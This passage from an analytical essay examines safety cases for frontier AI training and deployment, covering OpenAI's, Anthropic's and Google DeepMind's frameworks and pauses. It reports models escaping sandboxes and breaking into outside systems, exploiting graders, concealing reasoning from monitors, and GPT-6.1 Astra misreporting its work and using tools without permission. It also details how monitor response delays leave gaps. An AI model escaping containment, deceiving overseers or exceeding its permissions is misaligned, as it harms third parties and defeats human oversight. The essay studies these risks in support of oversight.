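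The brake pads involve both kinds of work. Finding every result that used the old part number is clerical, and a computer does it faster and more reliably than a person. Realising that dust might settle on the scanner takes knowledge of the robot and some imagination. A team that saves a week on the clerical work could spend one of those days walking round the robot with the mechanic. None of these trials measured whether teams do this or take on more work instead.

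Automation can also make weak evidence look strong. Britto points out that when the same model writes the code, the specification and the tests, all three may contain the same mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent has misread the stopping requirement, perhaps by assuming that the person stands still. If it writes 200 tests from the same reading, all of them can pass and the chance of a misreading is still 5%. Now suppose an engineer writes one test from the original requirement, which would catch such a misreading nine times out of ten. If the software passes that test, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

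The company could therefore run the automatic tests on every change and still require, for each major claim, some evidence from a person who has not seen the agent's work. Graydon and Lehman suggest another comparison that researchers have neglected, between models and printed checklists. If models find doubts by absorbing common patterns from old safety cases, engineers might do as well with a checklist of those patterns, and they would have to think about each one.

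## Whether assurance can wait when training itself carries risk

Most arguments for postponing assurance assume that a system can hurt few people before release, as when the warehouse robot runs in a fenced hall. The deployment-based safety cases proposed for AI in 2024 mostly share this assumption, although Buhl and colleagues also wanted developers to explain why a system was safe enough to develop.

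### How a model can cause harm before its release

In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a model attempts many tasks. A grader, usually another program, scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model learning to write software has to run code, and one learning to do research may need outside tools and data. Such a model therefore acts on real computers long before any customer can use it.

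Unlike the robot in its fence, a model might look for a way around its restrictions, because it can sometimes score higher by doing so than by respecting them. If the grader doesn't notice, training reinforces the behavior. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A smaller escape followed on 20 September. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a model in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

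OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability. But training produces the capability, so a model can cross the "Critical" threshold in the middle of a run, before anybody has measured it. OpenAI decided only on 7 August, some weeks after the Hugging Face incident, that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities.

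Using a model internally also creates risk. Employees may give an unreleased model access to company messages, code and infrastructure, where a mistake or a deliberate attack could do damage that customers never see. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models the company has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

### What OpenAI wants developers to show before a run

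OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, without waiting for a capability threshold. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company doubts that such a case can yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody could see at the level below.

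The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Each of the main guidelines addresses a doubt that a developer could write down before the training run.

| Doubt about the run | What the guidelines ask for |
|---|---|
| Training may reward cheating | AI agents and people check the training data, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the tasks |
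| The model may behave well only in tests | Developers track how often it recognises a test, and set levels that block further progress |
| The model may escape | Versions of the model from the run itself attack the sandbox (the closed environment in which it works) and every service it could reach |
| Staff may notice an escape too late | A live monitor alerts somebody on call and automatically pauses the run |
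| Nobody may be able to reconstruct what happened | Records of the agents' actions go into storage that nobody can alter |

Another guideline is to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders. If graders penalized the model for writing that it planned to cheat, it could learn to cheat without writing down the plan, and the monitor would lose its best warning sign.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz outlines the proposed reviews in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Staff record dissent in "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then have to approve the run. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to refuse isn't limited to one level of management. The three proposed approvers all work for the company that wants the model,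 so they lack the independence that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted for NASA's technical authority.

Mowshowitz also worries about trying to list every remaining risk, since incomplete hazard lists are an old problem. He would count an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would make the record more useful, because if a company counts only escapes, a sandbox that stops 50 attempts in a month looks the same as one that nobody has tested.

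### Safeguards at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next one.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Safeguards that carry the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes with no live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' practical work, including company code and messages | Alignment, controls built into the system, and live monitoring |
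| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | Alignment and controls built into the system |

Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI relies on alignment least during training because that is when it has the least evidence that the model is aligned. It therefore starts with strong containment and relaxes it as the evidence improves. The robot company would do much the same if it let the robot out of the hall only after the braking trials.

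OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The review offers outsiders little protection because the company can choose to skip it.

The layers could also fail together. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites unnamed sources who told Axios that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning. A model that could do this well might pass its alignment tests and evade its monitors for the same reason. A sandbox wouldn't depend on reading the model's reasoning, which is a good reason to keep the sandbox strong.

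### How fast a monitor has to be

A gap passes the containment test only if the developer can detect a problem and respond before the harm occurs. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flagged worrying activity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). If the activity had probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. By November, according to IT之家, OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of the command.

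If each step took its full time, the model would keep running for about an hour after the first flag. That is soon enough to interrupt a break-in that takes a day, but too late to stop an agent from sending a stolen password, which can take a second. The automatic pause in the September guidelines would remove the half-hour of deliberation. Cutting the cluster off from the internet helps more, because it doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time.

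The guidelines also call for monitors that miss very few dangerous actions, and such monitors tend to raise false alarms. Suppose a run includes a million attempts at tasks, 10 of which are dangerous, and the monitor catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alert in 100 would be real. OpenAI therefore screens the alerts in steps. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company estimates that this screening adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors.

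Monitoring can't wait until after the training run, because it has to protect people during the run. Somebody could still investigate later using stored records, but by then an escaped agent could have done its damage.

Evidence of alignment is harder to collect. OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that it cannot test a model in every situation and has to rely on substitutes. It found that models which often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in practice, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but less useful for predicting how often one would misbehave. OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment during training and uses them to decide whether to continue. No developer could have gathered this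 evidence before the run.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. According to Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where this might be unsafe.

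This is good evidence that a review before release can change a decision at OpenAI. However, OpenAI gave up less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and the company hoped to train future models from the same base. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on television that the decision was part of normal business, since users wouldn't have liked the model. The case doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a model that users loved while a rival was ahead.

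The tests also came too late to protect anyone during training. A model that takes unauthorised steps can do so in a research cluster as well as in a customer's office. A developer that finds this tendency in the final tests has already run the model many times, and the additional training adds further risk.

In a stronger example, missing evidence delayed the training itself. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had provided more evidence of alignment. It had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research environments.

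### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its second regular Risk Report in August 2026, covering February to July. According to rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. No register could have listed the gap, because nobody at the company had noticed it.

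The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence because Anthropic's best tests for it had saturated. When a model passes every test, the tests can't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than they require.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the same part of the previous report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR also doubted the survey evidence, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Both the February report and the review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. When the review appeared in May, it therefore already left out an important model, the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

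Anthropic said in the August report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR concluded in November that the report understated the acceleration, though according to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR affirmed that the risk was low.

Faster AI progress weakens any assurance done on a fixed schedule. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month report has to cover what used to be a year's worth of change, and safety staff have half as long to examine each new ability. OpenAI's proposal avoids part of this problem by tying the documentation to each training run. Anthropic's reports, however, cover all its models, so they might reveal a danger that no single run's safety case would include.

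Mowshowitz was sceptical at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits Anthropic with volunteering alarming information. The company also keeps a list of safety goals that resembles a debt register. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it promised a better internal method for finding ways round its weapons filters by 1 January 2027, with "moderate confidence" of success. It completed this goal on 6 October.

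### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's leaders have endorsed the general aim of slowing down until safety work catches up. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, supported a September essay arguing for this by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hassabis had already proposed an American standards body, modelled on the body through which US brokers regulate themselves.

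Google also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, signatories should monitor models during both training and deployment, have an internal team oversee the controls, have an outside party independently assess these practices, and designate an independent board committee to receive reports from the internal team and the outside assessor. These commitments are voluntary, and none requires a finished safety case before a training run.

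In a pilot with Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside the four companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is one of the few outside reviews of Google's unreleased systems, but it covers a single month.

### What the written frameworks promise

Before these changes, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without solving open scientific problems.

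One group of criteria covers "assurance processes", which here means ways of producing positive evidence of safety when containing a model and restricting its use aren't enough. A safety case is one example. These processes matter most for loss of control, where the model itself may work against the other safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and that companies usually described research they hoped to do.

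The policies also left the companies a lot of discretion. Many companies said they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, and it was often unclear who could make that decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure what companies had written down, not whether the policies were good or were followed. A careful company with a vague policy could score lower than a careless one with a better document. But a written promise can have legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they break it, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

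### Whether the companies follow their rules

By December 2026 there was some practice to compare with the promises.

| Stated rule or commitment | What has happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: critical models need safeguards during development | It delayed its largest run and paused many Astra workloads, but continued those that met its new standards |
| OpenAI: a review before each new stage | It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra |
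| OpenAI: pause training when necessary | It stopped for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September |
| Anthropic: regular risk reports | It published reports in February and August, and METR found that the second understated the acceleration |
| White House Accord: independent assessments | OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November |

Most of this comes from the companies themselves. Both of OpenAI's stops followed an escape, so they show only that the company will stop after something has gone wrong, which is less than a safety case is meant to achieve. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

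The outside assessments should provide better evidence. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, another evaluator, will have six people inside the company for four months to test four claims, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal an attempt. These are close to the top-level claims of a safety case, and outsiders will be looking for defeaters.

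OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to suppress a finding because it is unfavourable. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Rules may also matter less than the people applying them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, argues in an essay quoted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that the industry has to change its culture as well as its rules.

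### Why the companies go ahead with gaps open

Some of the evidence comes only from training, which is one reason to train before closing the gaps in a safety case. OpenAI's smaller runs serve the same purpose as the robot company's early trials with a loaded trolley. This is a sound reason for a small run in a strong sandbox but a weaker one for the largest run, because OpenAI expects each new level of capability to bring surprises that a smaller model may not reveal.

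OpenAI hopes that each generation of AI will help make the next one safer. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, makes this argument in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) and cites the benefits that AI could bring to medicine and science. He describes a limited period in which defenders can use advanced models to strengthen important systems before attackers have anything comparable. A long pause would use up some of that time.

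Of the reasons to let assurance wait, competition is probably the hardest to dismiss. Lehane expects other developers, including those that give their models away, to approach today's most advanced capabilities, and says that safety work inside individual companies won't be enough. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's current policy drops the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about the risks.

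The competitive argument against pausing depends on what rivals do and how long the pause lasts. If rivals carried on, a careful company that paused might leave the most advanced models to less careful ones. If they slowed down too, or if the pause were short, the company would give up little. OpenAI stopped for two weeks in the summer and still released a leading model around the start of September, so short pauses seem manageable, but nobody has tried a long one. Whatever rivals do, an open gap is just as dangerous to the people whose computers an escaped agent might attack.

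Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks OpenAI wrongly assumes that reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He would allow it only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it were limited and the company could and did pay for it, but he would not accept potentially unlimited damage. Under that test, a developer that is insured and has written down the gaps still can't treat a training run's assurance debt as acceptable until it has evidence that the sandbox, the monitors and the people with power to stop the run can keep a failure small.
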